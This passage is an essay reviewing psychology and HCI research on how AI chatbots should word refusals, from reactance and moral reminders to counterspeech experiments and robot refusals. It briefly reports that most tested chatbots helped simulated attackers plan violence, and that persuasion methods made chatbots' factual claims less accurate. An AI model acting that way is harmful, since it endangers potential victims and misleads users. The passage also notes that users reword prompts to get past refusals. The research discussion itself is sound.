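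But every group also heard the rule, so the three reasons were not alternatives. The harm was a small loss to a large charity, much less vivid than the betrayal of a partner. Participants' only reason to jump the light was a little money, and some may have treated waiting as part of the job.

The experiment does show how much people's willingness to follow a rule depends on others. Only about a fifth of participants said they would wait regardless of what others did or thought. Of those who watched six others jump the light, 55% waited, compared with 77% of those who watched nobody. Watching others obey made little difference. A user who has seen people share jailbreaks online may therefore respect a chatbot's rules less, and a statement that most users follow the rules might not restore that respect.

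If many people obey a rule without being given a reason, a poor reason might work as well as a good one. A 1978 experiment by the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz seems to support this. They had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the person asking had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. When the person gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed.

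With 20 pages, however, the empty reason made no difference. Only 24% of people agreed when given either that reason or none, compared with 42% when given the real reason. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people paid attention to the reason even when the request was small.

"I can't help because my guidelines don't allow it" is close to an empty reason, since it mostly repeats that the model won't help. If the photocopier results apply here, it might satisfy a curious user who loses little by giving up. The jealous spouse has more at stake and will probably notice how little it explains. The comparison is loose, though, because the people at the photocopier were deciding whether to grant a favour, while the user is deciding whether to accept a refusal.

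### What a private chat lacks

Moderators act in public. When Facebook deleted a comment in a short thread, other people in the thread also broke fewer rules. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, found that Reddit users who saw an explanation of why somebody else's post was removed later posted more. A private chat has no bystanders to learn from a refusal, and nobody whose opinion the user might fear.

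A refused chatbot user also loses less than someone whose post is removed. The poster has wasted the effort of writing and may have embarrassed themselves, but they also had their say, if only briefly. The chatbot user hasn't received anything yet, so they still want it as much as before, and trying again takes a few seconds.

The biggest difference is that an abusive forum comment is itself the harm. A member who follows the forum's rule therefore stops doing harm, but a spouse who follows the chatbot's policy can still read their partner's messages.

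### How precise should the rule be?

When a refusal states a precise rule, a user whose intent was misread, such as the widow who wants her late husband's messages, can more easily ask for what is allowed. But a determined user, such as the jealous spouse, also learns where the limit is.

| Rule appeal | What the widow learns | What the spouse learns |
|---|---|---|
| Vague: "That goes against my guidelines." | Almost nothing; she may conclude that nobody will help her | Almost nothing, but rewording might help |
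| Medium: "My guidelines don't allow help with reading someone's messages without their permission." | Permission is the problem, so she should explain that her husband has died | Permission is the problem, so a false claim to have it might work |
| Precise: the medium version, plus "If the owner has died, I can help you ask the account provider about access." | What to ask for and where to go | There is an exception, but the provider may want proof of a death |

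In this case, the precise version helps the widow most and gives the spouse little more than the medium version does, because the exception sends users to someone who can check their claim. A chatbot usually can't check whether a user has permission, so an exception that depends only on the user's word encourages lying. Developers could therefore be specific about exceptions that somebody else verifies and more general about the rest.

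The Reddit data give this some support. For formatting mistakes, which people can easily correct, Zhou and colleagues found fewer repeat violations after more logically argued explanations. For harmful content, they found few features of wording associated with better results. They also cite a 2023 study by Gonçalves and colleagues in which people considered a removal less fair when the message only pointed to general guidelines. None of these researchers measured whether stating a rule precisely helped anyone get around it.

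A vague refusal probably doesn't hide the limit for long. A chatbot answers every retry immediately, so a determined user can find out what it allows by asking ten times, but the widow may take the first refusal as final. Vagueness is easier to justify when the content is very dangerous and the developer watches for repeated attempts, because each extra try gives the developer another chance to notice and close the account.

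## When does an explanation provoke defiance?

An explanation is most likely to provoke defiance when it orders, threatens or insults the user, which it can do whether it appeals to harm, rules or legal consequences. Forceful wording irritates people, though the average effect is small. A few experiments suggest that some irritated people then do what the message told them not to do, but there is much less evidence for this.

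### A threatened freedom

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, divide it into four steps:

1. A person believes that they are free to do something and able to do it.
2. Somebody threatens that freedom or takes it away.
3. The person feels an urge to get it back. More severe threats produce a stronger urge.
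4. The person tries to restore the freedom. They may do the forbidden thing (the boomerang effect), encourage others to do it, or attack whoever made the threat.

People feel reactance only over freedoms they already thought they had. A jealous spouse who believes that couples shouldn't have secrets will feel entitled to read the partner's messages, and may resent a chatbot that disagrees. A spouse who already considers the partner's phone private has less reason to resent it.

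Any refusal, even one without an explanation, takes away the spouse's freedom to get the answer in that chat. An explanation can also threaten the spouse's freedom to read the messages. The spouse can restore the freedom to get an answer by rewording the request or opening another chatbot, and the freedom to read the messages by picking up the phone and reading them. The spouse may instead insult the chatbot, which would look bad in a log but hurt nobody.

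### Measuring reactance

Brehm doubted that anyone could measure reactance directly, so for decades researchers inferred it from its supposed effects. If a health campaign failed, they could blame reactance without checking whether anyone had felt it. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, credits James Dillard and Lijiang Shen with changing this in 2005. In experiments on flossing and student drinking, Dillard and Shen compared four models of reactance: counter-arguing alone, anger alone, both with separate effects, and a mixture in which the two can't be separated. The mixture fitted best, and anger and counter-arguing contributed about equally to it.

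In their method, people who have just read a message rate from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated it made them, then write down whatever they were thinking as they read. Trained assistants split these notes into single thoughts, discard feelings and anything irrelevant, and count the thoughts that go against the message.

Researchers usually ask about the threat to freedom separately, with items such as "The message tried to make a decision for me", because a message can annoy people for other reasons, such as bad grammar. With a refusal, an obvious other reason is that users didn't get what they asked for. Users' low ratings of ethical refusals are therefore not evidence of reactance by themselves.

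In 2013, the communication researcher Stephen Rains pooled 20 studies with 4,942 participants and again found that the mixture of anger and negative thoughts fitted the data best. A newer meta-analysis, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), covers 33 studies and found that forceful language had a correlation of 0.21 with anger and 0.17 with negative thoughts. The correlation with anger means that a randomly chosen reader of a forceful message would be angrier than a randomly chosen reader of a mild one about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

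The effect on persuasion is probably smaller still. Anger correlated at −0.23 with outcomes such as agreeing with the message. If forceful language reduced persuasion only by making people angry, multiplying the two correlations would give about −0.05. The mild message would then be more persuasive in about 53% of such pairs, or about 54% if we also count negative thoughts. Even that may be too high, because people who already disagree with a message are presumably more likely to get angry at it.

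Average results may understate how strongly refused users react. Some people are much quicker than others to feel restricted. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a study in which a message calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory provoked more reactance than one calling it voluntary, but only among such people. Reynolds-Tylus writes that they are also more likely to take health risks such as smoking. If they are also more likely to ask chatbots for forbidden things, refused users will be quicker to feel restricted than the average study participant.

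### From irritation to action

This research mostly measures feelings, attitudes and intentions, which may not match what people do. An annoyed user, for example, may still leave the partner's phone alone. A few studies did look at behaviour.

In 1976, James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders published the field experiment that most resembles a refusal. Some walls had a sign reading "Do not write on these walls under any circumstances", while others had one reading "Please don't write on these walls". According to Changing Minds, a website about persuasion, the walls with the stricter sign had far more graffiti a couple of weeks later. *Reactance and Norm Appeal in Anti-Littering Messages* (Reich and Robertson, 1979) reports three experiments with 390 children at public swimming pools, in which explicit commands not to litter led to more littering than appeals to social norms did.

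Rosenberg and colleagues also cite a 1991 study in which college students drank more after forceful messages against alcohol than after milder ones. In another study, underage students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21.

These results show that strict wording can do worse than polite wording, but not that it does worse than no message at all. If the polite sign halved the graffiti and the strict one had no effect, the walls with the strict sign would have twice as much graffiti. A message can also annoy people and still work. The legal warnings on the fake pornography site threatened visitors with arrest, and more people turned back than without a warning. Reactance probably makes most warnings less effective rather than counterproductive.

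Graffiti may also be unusually sensitive to reactance. Writing on a wall where a sign forbids it is a joke in itself, takes little effort and carries little risk. Jailbreaking a chatbot for fun is similar, so a stern refusal might well encourage curious users. Someone who wants to read a partner's messages is trying to find something out, so their decision probably depends more on suspicion than on the chatbot's tone.

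Polite refusals may not stop people from asking again. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) describes an earlier study of how people refuse requests from friends. Softening a refusal with words such as "may" or "could" made it seem polite, but did not necessarily make the friend less likely to repeat the request. Repeating a request is closer to retrying a prompt in a chatbot than any rating of anger is.

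### Wording that raises or lowers reactance

The evidence is strongest for commands and claims that leave no room for disagreement, such as "you must" and "it is impossible to deny". Reynolds-Tylus lists studies that found such language ineffective on subjects from sunscreen to meningitis, among adolescents, students and other adults. But clear advice tends to sound like an order. A vague message avoids this but may leave people unsure what it recommends.

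A message that insults the reader can also be less effective. In one study that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, adolescents had lower intentions to use cannabis after an advertisement that said "It's your health, your body, your brain" than after one that said "Only complete idiots would do drugs". The advertisements differed in more than the insult, so the result is only suggestive evidence about the effect of blame.

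People also react more strongly to a source that has power over them or speaks as an authority, and less strongly to someone like themselves. A chatbot can avoid sounding like an official, even though it can't easily pass for a peer.

Merely mentioning bad consequences doesn't seem to cause reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance* found practically no difference in reactance between messages about what people lose by ignoring advice and messages about what they gain by following it (a correlation of −0.02). So a refusal can probably mention prosecution without provoking much more anger than one that mentions a benefit, as long as it doesn't sound like a threat.

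Offering a choice helps reduce defiance. In a 2015 study, Shen found less reactance when a message about skin cancer let readers choose between sunscreen and protective clothing than when it recommended only one. A refusal could similarly give the suspicious spouse two options, such as talking to the partner or seeing a counsellor.

Another option is to end with a line such as "The choice is yours," but results are mixed. Reynolds-Tylus describes an experiment in which such a line made a message about exercise seem less threatening, and another in which it helped a message about recycling only when the rest of the message was forceful. In radio advertisements for organ donation, a line of under ten words made no difference. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that the line can backfire after a mild message, possibly because it reminds people of a pressure they hadn't noticed.

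In a refusal, telling the user that the choice is theirs can also be plainly wrong. If a suspicious spouse asks for help reading their partner's messages, "Whether you read the messages is up to you" sounds like permission and leaves out the partner's privacy. "How you deal with your suspicion is up to you" gives the spouse some freedom without suggesting that it includes reading the messages.

In two studies of advertisements against smoking and drunk driving, feeling empathy for somebody else reduced viewers' reactance. This differs from a chatbot telling users that it understands how they feel, so the finding supports describing the partner's experience more than it supports sympathising with the spouse. Similarly, in another experiment, educational material for people with diabetes provoked less reactance when it stressed how their choices affected family and friends than when it stressed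 the effects on themselves.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to harming others. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies on personal health, with 10,658 participants in total. It left out studies on acts that benefit others, such as organ donation, according to PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*. Most people think what they eat and drink is their own business, but fewer would say that about what they do to someone else, so a firm refusal to help harm another person may seem more legitimate than a firm order to eat vegetables.

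### Three ways for a chatbot to disagree

Cox and colleagues tested reactance to a chatbot directly. They asked 158 Americans to imagine two situations in which they were about to break a good resolution. In one, they had high blood pressure and had decided to eat better, but now wanted a large fast-food meal. Participants told the chatbot their plan, and it tried to change their minds in one of three styles.

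The direct chatbot told users what not to do and what to do instead. The polite one made suggestions, such as "have you considered trying a lighter meal". The third used what the researchers call verbal leakage. It seemed to blurt out its disapproval and then correct itself: "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle."

Participants rated each message from 1 to 7 and described in their own words how it affected their plan. A researcher who didn't know which style each participant had seen sorted these answers.

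| Style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness | Plan unaffected | Would change plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 | 52% | 11% |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 27% | 33% |
| Verbal leakage | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 40% | 22% |

The polite chatbot caused the least anger and persuaded the most people. Some participants who got the direct chatbot described a boomerang effect, including one who wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm".

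But the direct style was also at a disadvantage because the researchers' instructions did not require it to include reasons. The other two styles were free to include them, and some polite messages explained that a meal would be healthier. Part of the difference may therefore come from whether a message gave a reason. This is a serious limitation for a developer deciding whether to explain a refusal. Cox and colleagues suggest studying how different types of explanation affect reactance.

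The experiment also suggests that anger is an imperfect guide to persuasion. Verbal leakage made people about as angry as the direct style did, yet about twice as many said they would change their plans. Some participants liked being called out by the chatbot, while others felt ashamed or thought it was rude. Some found the polite chatbot bland, and one expected to forget what it had said. That would be a drawback for a refusal meant to influence what the spouse does that night.

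When the plan affected society rather than the participant, such as wasting water or not voting, people found the direct chatbot less persuasive (2.39 versus 2.84). They were also somewhat angrier, though this difference could easily be due to chance. This counts a little against the idea that people accept firmness more readily when others are affected. However, none of these scenarios had an identifiable victim, and many people regard voting as a private decision.

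The chatbot also didn't refuse requests. It gave advice that people could ignore, and "have you considered" would be an odd way to refuse. Cox and colleagues mention research that found people generally preferred robots to respond to inappropriate requests directly and formally, so users may want gentle wording in advice but plain wording in a refusal.

### Harm, rules and law

Reactance theory doesn't rank the three appeals, because each has features that could provoke users and features that could calm them.

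| Appeal | What might provoke the spouse | What might calm the spouse |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | It can imply blame, and it openly tries to change the spouse's mind | It draws attention to the partner, and may make the limit seem fair |
| Rule | It can seem arbitrary, and comes from a company that controls the service | It limits only what the chatbot does |
| Legal | It can sound like a threat from a powerful authority | The chatbot didn't make the law, and the spouse may accept that nobody is free to break it |

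Of the three appeals, citing a rule should least threaten the spouse's freedom to read the messages, since it doesn't mention whether they should read them. But it draws attention to the spouse's freedom to get the answer, which is easy to restore by trying another chatbot. Citing a rule might therefore cause less anger than citing harm but lead to more circumvention.

The theory doesn't clearly predict whether an appeal to harm or to law would provoke more defiance. The result should depend on what the spouse already believes. Someone who feels entitled to read the messages may see an appeal to the partner's privacy as taking the partner's side, and may see the law as either an outrage or a neutral fact. Wording could matter more than the kind of reason. For example, "you're hurting someone who trusts you" would probably provoke more anger than "this can be a crime", but "it would invade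 their privacy" would probably provoke less than "you will go to prison".

Even a clear ranking of the appeals by how much they anger users wouldn't show which one prevents the most harm. A legal warning might make ten users furious and frighten twenty others into stopping, and reactance theory covers only the first group.

### Rewriting an accusing refusal

Suppose a chatbot gives the spouse this reply: "You must not read your partner's messages. You're only doing this because you can't control your jealousy. It would invade their privacy, and if you do it, you will end up in court."

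A developer could remove the three most provocative features one at a time.

1. **Blame.** "You must not read your partner's messages. It would invade their privacy, and if you do it, you will end up in court." The reply no longer guesses at the user's motives or character.
2. **Command.** "I won't help with reading your partner's messages. It would invade their privacy, and if you do it, you will end up in court." The first sentence now limits what the chatbot does instead of telling the user what to do.
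3. **Threat.** "I won't help with reading your partner's messages. It would invade their privacy, and in many countries it is a crime." The law is still there, but as a fact.

Removing the blame seems the safest change. The accusation adds no reason to stop, and it may be false. Dropping the command also loses little, since the chatbot can't enforce it. The third change is more doubtful, because a threat that provokes some users may deter others. This threat was also untrue, since hardly anyone can know that a snooping spouse will end up in court. A more accurate version, "you could be prosecuted", would keep some of the deterrence.

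Nobody has tested these versions against one another. Even the final version still refuses, so some users will resent it however it is worded.

### Refusing twice

Users who argue with a refusal usually get another one, and researchers disagree about what a second threat does. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a proposed "reactive spiral", in which someone who is still angry about one message becomes more sensitive to the next. They also describe an opposite "decoy" effect, in which people vent their anger at a first message and then resist a second one less. But the decoy effect requires a separate message to draw anger away from the one that matters. A chatbot that repeats its refusal sends the same message twice, so the spiral seems more likely.

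People try hardest to regain a freedom when this seems moderately difficult. When it seems impossible, they try less hard and can also give up. If a chatbot refuses four times and gives in on the fifth, users learn that persistence works. Consistent refusals might eventually discourage them, at least from asking that chatbot, and each refusal could be a single sentence that doesn't repeat the moral point.

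## Can moral argument from a machine change what people do?

Machines can change people's beliefs by arguing with them, but there is little evidence that moral arguments from machines change what people do. The best evidence on behaviour comes from short replies to hateful tweets, and it is inconsistent. In two experiments, people were more likely to delete their tweet after a reply about the people it hurt, but in a third they were less likely to. Researchers who study robots and chatbots have mostly collected judgements and ratings rather than measuring behaviour.

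A chatbot that objects on moral grounds can give a reason in one sentence ("It would invade your partner's privacy"), rebuke the user ("You should be ashamed of asking"), or discuss the plan over several turns. Evidence that one of these changes what people do isn't evidence that the others do. For example, a conversation may persuade someone whom a single sentence wouldn't, but only if they keep talking to the chatbot.

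### Reminding people of their morals

For years, the best-known evidence that a brief moral message can change behaviour was an experiment that Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published in 2008. Some participants first wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, while others listed ten books they had read in high school. They all then searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to exactly 10. Two participants, chosen at random, would get $10 for each grid they said they had solved. Half of the participants kept the page with the grids, so nobody could check their claims.

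Among people who could cheat, those who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and those who had listed commandments claimed 2.77. When cheating was impossible, both groups solved about 3.1. Listing commandments therefore seemed to have eliminated cheating.

Ten years later, 25 laboratories repeated the experiment (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018, *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*). The main analysis used the 19 laboratories that met the inclusion criteria or had an approved exception. Among people who could cheat, those who had listed commandments claimed 0.11 more grids than those who had listed books (95% interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more). The key comparison included 2,294 people, and the original had 106.

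The replication is a weaker test than its size suggests, because hardly anyone cheated. People who had listed books claimed only 0.15 more grids when they could cheat than when they couldn't, so a moral reminder had almost no cheating to prevent. A reminder might still restrain people under stronger temptation, but the original result is no longer a good reason to expect that.

Listing commandments is most like the general lessons that some models add to refusals, such as "everyone deserves to be treated with respect". Neither mentions the act that the person is considering. An appeal to the partner's privacy does mention it, so it could work even if general reminders don't.

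A 2021 experiment by Boyoung Kim and colleagues came closer to testing this. Before people had a chance to earn more money by cheating, a robot urged them to be honest, appealing to duty, to virtue or to the obligations of a person's role. Overall, the advice didn't detectably reduce cheating, although there was preliminary evidence that the appeal to duty worked better than the other two. This result deserves more attention than most in this area because a machine gave the advice and the researchers recorded what people did.

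### Replies to hateful tweets

*Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, by Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, tested moral messages on people who had already done something harmful. Starting in late 2020, the researchers used accounts that looked like ordinary users to reply to racist and xenophobic tweets. They randomly assigned 1,350 people who had posted such tweets to get one of three replies or none. One reply described the victims' feelings, for example "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this". Another warned that friends and family could see the tweet, and the third was a humorous picture of an animal with a request to stop tweeting.

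People who got the empathy reply were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the tweet. They also sent about 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks, though this could be chance. They sent about 92 fewer tweets of any kind, and the xenophobic share of their tweets didn't reliably fall, so some of them may simply have used Twitter less. The other two replies had no reliable effect.

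In a follow-up with 2,102 tweets, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) compared a message that merely disapproved with three that drew attention to the victims. One of the three asked senders to recall being attacked online themselves. Senders deleted 5.1% of tweets that got no reply, 6.6% after disapproval and 8.7% after a message about the victims' perspective. Only the last figure was reliably higher than with no reply. None of the messages reliably reduced the share of senders' posts that were xenophobic over the next four weeks.

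The third experiment used AI. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, had Llama 3, a Meta language model, write replies tailored to each hateful post. They compared these with standard messages written by people, again posting from accounts that looked human. Each reply either encouraged empathy or warned of consequences, such as damage to the sender's reputation. The study covered 2,664 users.

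The table compares each type of reply with no reply. It leaves out the humorous pictures.

| Experiment | Reply | Change in deletions (percentage points) | Later hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangartner and colleagues | Empathy | +8.4 | 1.3 fewer in four weeks, possibly chance |
| Hangartner and colleagues | Warning | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Gennaro and colleagues | Victims' perspective | +3.6 | No reliable change |
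| Gennaro and colleagues | Disapproval | +1.5, possibly chance | No reliable change |
| Bär and colleagues | Standard empathy | −3.2, possibly chance | No reliable change |
| Bär and colleagues | AI-written empathy | −3.4 | No reliable change |
| Bär and colleagues | Standard warning | +0.6, possibly chance | 1.0 fewer in two weeks |
| Bär and colleagues | AI-written warning | −1.9, possibly chance | No reliable change |

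The results of the third experiment are nearly the reverse of those of the first, which makes the earlier success of empathy look less dependable. I wouldn't conclude that empathy backfires, though. Bär and colleagues compared four types of reply with no reply on three outcomes each, and two of those 12 comparisons were statistically significant. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result nearly half the time.

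Tailoring the message didn't help either. People who got an AI-written warning posted 0.84 more hateful messages in the next two weeks than those who got a standard one. They may have recognised the text as machine-written, or found such a specific reply from a stranger intrusive. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) tested 36 ways of generating replies. A few simple ones, which used the conversation and the person's earlier posts, seemed more persuasive than a generic reply. Many others did no better or worse. However, the researchers asked paid raters to judge persuasiveness and didn't measure whether anyone's behaviour changed.

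A chatbot refusal differs from these replies. The people on Twitter could undo part of the harm with one click, in front of an audience, and they probably thought a person was talking to them. Hateful tweets got fewer likes after a message about the victims' perspective, and Gennaro and colleagues suggest that senders may respond to that loss of approval. The jealous spouse has no audience, knows the chatbot is a machine, and would have to give up something they still want.

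Gennaro and colleagues read the 418 replies that senders wrote to the messages. Senders repeated the hateful point or attacked the account in 180 of them, and apologised in only 13. The disapproving message didn't provoke noticeably more attacks than the others, which counts slightly against the idea that blame is what makes people defiant.

On the other hand, *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, a study of more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter, found that hate was lowest after people stated their opinions plainly and without insults. The researchers tried to compare similar discussions, but people may still be more likely to reply calmly when a discussion is already calm.

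### When a robot objects

Much of the research on machines that object to immoral requests involves robots. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) argue that people naturally see talking robots as moral agents, so a robot can weaken a norm just by seeming willing to break it. They worry that even a clarifying question can do this. If an unethical order is ambiguous, a robot that asks which of two things the person means suggests that it would do either. A chatbot would make the same mistake if it asked the jealous spouse "Is it an iPhone or an Android?" before refusing.

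Preliminary data strongly supported the claim that such questions weaken people's application of a norm. The data were about 1,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (a ratio called the Bayes factor). This ratio measures the strength of the evidence, not how much the norm weakened, and the data concern moral judgements rather than behaviour. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) treats the effect as established and describes a robot system designed to avoid it.

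Citing inability might have a similar effect, because "I have no access to other people's phones" suggests that the only obstacle is technical. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, tested whether people want a robot to mention morality, inability or both when both apply. They showed 97 Americans videos in which someone orders a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman, which the robot would have struggled to do accurately. The cup was empty or contained water or hot coffee. Each participant saw three orders and chose the best of four refusals for each.

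| Reason in the refusal | Times chosen (of 291) |
|---|---|
| Morality only | 132 (45%) |
| Morality and inability | 126 (43%) |
| No reason | 20 (7%) |
| Inability only | 13 (4%) |

The choices hardly varied with how harmful or difficult the order was. This seems to conflict with the evidence from chatbot users, who rated technical refusals higher than ethical ones and sometimes preferred a refusal that blamed the system. The difference is probably because Hanson and colleagues asked bystanders, who can easily approve of a moral objection to somebody else's order. The person who gave the order might have chosen differently. One participant wanted the robot to mention inability because the person would then stop insisting, but the experiment didn't test this prediction.

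People also seem to want an objection to match the offence. Hanson and colleagues cite an experiment by Jackson, Wen and Williams in which people liked a robot less when the politeness of its response didn't fit the severity of the violation. A chatbot that can't tell the jealous spouse from the widow would struggle to choose the right tone.

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) compared two kinds of explained refusal. In the study, 54 people, mostly young Ukrainians, read ten short stories in which somebody gives a robot a dangerous order, such as lifting an overloaded crate. The robot obeyed, refused out of concern about harm (the empathic refusal), or refused and offered a safer alternative (the constructive refusal). On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 after an empathic refusal and 6.20 after a constructive one.

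These ratings show that people trust a robot more if it refuses to do something dangerous. They don't show that the explanation helped, because every robot that refused in the stories also explained why. Kuzmenko and Shvai also report that explained refusals help sustain trust in their simulation, but the simulated people respond according to formulas that the researchers wrote.

People may also give a machine less moral authority than a person. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, had participants read about a repairman who must decide whether to divert a runaway train, killing one miner to save four. A human or robot assistant advised him. On a scale from 0 to 7, participants' moral trust averaged 4.5 for the human and 3.7 for the robot, and they blamed the robot more for its advice. These averages leave out the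 39% of participants in the robot group who refused to blame a robot at all. If many chatbot users think the same way, they may see a chatbot's moral objection as a company's opinion rather than the judgement of someone who cares.

### Talking it over

Longer conversations have produced the clearest changes of mind. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had a chatbot argue against it over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later, a far more lasting effect than most short messages have.

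Conversation seems to help with political persuasion too. From experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 that chatbots changed political attitudes more by talking with people than by giving them a single written message. Chatbots that made more factual claims were more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make those claims less accurate.

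Both findings concern beliefs and attitudes, and both depended on the chatbot having facts to offer about public matters. A chatbot can explain the law to the jealous spouse, but it has no evidence about whether the partner is cheating, and the spouse may already agree that reading someone's messages is wrong.

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) studied moral judgements directly by giving 165 people in Russia a series of dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some answered alone. Others joined a video call with six actors, four of whom answered before them, or first heard the answers of a synthetic voice they believed was an AI. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors and the voice gave answers that contradicted common moral opinion. For some participants, the voice added a one- or two-sentence justification, for example that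 an option would save more lives.

The researchers measured how far people's answers were from the ones they had heard, so lower scores mean more conformity. The average was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the human majority. Adding a reason made the AI considerably more influential. Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI with reasons was about as influential as a human majority, but the experiment was too small to rule out a difference between them as large as the one between the AI with reasons and the AI without.

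Participants gave their answers aloud and also wrote them on a private form. In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 3% in the group with the AI that gave reasons. People apparently pretended to agree with the actors but not with the machine. Venerina and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI really changed people's moral views and that the change may last. The result may only mean that people don't bother to be polite to a machine. The researchers didn't ask participants again later, and nobody had to act on their answers.

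Still, this experiment offers some support for explaining a refusal. Participants tended to dismiss the AI as badly trained when it gave no reasons, while some of those who heard its reasons said they had reconsidered because of them. The experiment also shows the danger of giving reasons, because the AI was arguing for answers that most people would consider wrong.

Discussion's biggest practical problem is that few refused users would take part, whereas the participants in these experiments had agreed to listen. In Kireyev's chatbot logs, about 86% of refusals of an opening request ended the conversation, and most users who stayed pressed for the refused content. Even if a good conversation persuaded a fifth of those who stayed, it would succeed after only about 3 in 100 refusals. A single sentence in the refusal reaches far more people, including those about to leave.

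### From a changed mind to a changed act

Persuading someone that an act is wrong may not stop them from doing it. Bär and colleagues mention the "intention-behavior gap", where people who say they are willing to behave well often don't. The jealous spouse might sincerely agree with the chatbot at nine in the evening, then pick up the partner's phone at midnight, when the spouse is more upset and no longer reading the chatbot's argument.

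Many people also do things they consider wrong, as long as they can still think of themselves as decent. Mazar and colleagues were testing this theory, and other evidence supports it despite the failed replication. Verschuere and colleagues describe a study in which people rolled a die in private and could earn more by reporting higher numbers. The reported rolls averaged 3.63, compared with 3.5 if everyone had been honest and 6 if everyone had lied as much as possible. Similarly, the spouse might read only the last few messages and feel that this hardly counts.

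In 1957, the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that young offenders mostly accept society's rules but use excuses to neutralise their guilt before breaking them. They described five kinds of excuse.

| Excuse | What the spouse might think | What the chatbot might reply |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | "Anyone this worried would look." | "You can be this worried and still ask them." |
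| Denying the injury | "They'll never know, so it can't hurt them." | "It takes away their privacy even if they never find out." |
| Denying the victim | "They're cheating, so they deserve it." | "You suspect that, but you don't know it." |
| Condemning the critics | "Tech companies spy on everyone. Who are they to lecture me?" | "Forget what I think. How would your partner see it?" |
| Appealing to a higher loyalty | "I need to know for the children's sake." | "A counsellor or a lawyer could help you protect them." |

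The usual one-sentence appeal to the partner's privacy addresses only the second excuse. A spouse can accept that snooping invades privacy in general and still feel justified because the partner deserves it. Condemning the critics is especially easy when the critic is a company's chatbot, and a rebuke encourages it.

This is the best argument for discussing the plan, because the spouse's answers would show which excuse matters. But a spouse who has to defend the plan may also think of better excuses for it. Critics of Sykes and Matza have long pointed out that people may invent their excuses after the act. If so, answering those excuses beforehand would prevent little.

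## Is it honest and fair to moralise, cite policy or warn of the law?

All three appeals can be honest and fair, but a moral reason can insult someone who meant no harm, the policy cited can be a bad one, and a legal warning can be false. At present, a warning that the company may tell the police is realistic for users who threaten violence or look for images of child abuse, but misleading for nearly everyone else, including the jealous spouse.

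### Giving a moral reason

Giving a moral reason treats the user as someone who can weigh it. "It would invade your partner's privacy" gives the user something to accept, dispute or correct, which a bare refusal doesn't. When someone is planning serious harm, saying nothing about the victims can also look like indifference. In March 2026, researchers published a report that tested ten chatbots in simulated conversations with people planning violent attacks. According to Android Authority's *Only one major AI chatbot actively pushed back on violent attack planning*, eight were willing to help, and only Claude actively discouraged the attackers.

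Paternalism usually means interfering with people for their own good, and this refusal protects the partner, not the spouse who asked. Some people find any moral comment from a chatbot paternalistic, but that complaint fits better when users risk only their own health or money. It also fits a long lecture, which implies that the user has never thought about privacy.

A chatbot that gives a moral reason may also accuse an innocent user. If it tells the widow that she is violating her husband's privacy, it insults her at a terrible time, and much of the insult comes from assuming facts it doesn't have. It could instead say, "I can't help with opening someone's phone without their permission, because it would invade their privacy." That describes an act the widow may not be committing, and she can easily explain why. She may still feel accused, and no wording can fully prevent that while the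 chatbot refuses to help her.

Moralising is more worrying at scale, when one company's model gives the same verdict to millions of people who came for help with something else. A newspaper columnist's readers mostly chose to read the column, and other columnists disagree. However, the company already enforces its verdict by refusing, and leaving out the reason would only hide that verdict. The objection matters more for topics on which decent people disagree, such as erotica or assisted dying, than for those on which nearly everyone agrees, such as poisoning people.

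### Citing policy

A rule appeal makes no claim about the user's character, so the widow and the spouse can get the same reply without either being called a bad person. Users can also look up a published rule, predict what it forbids and complain to the company that wrote it. OpenAI points out that its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, don't replace users' legal and ethical duties, so "our policy forbids it" means only that the company won't help.

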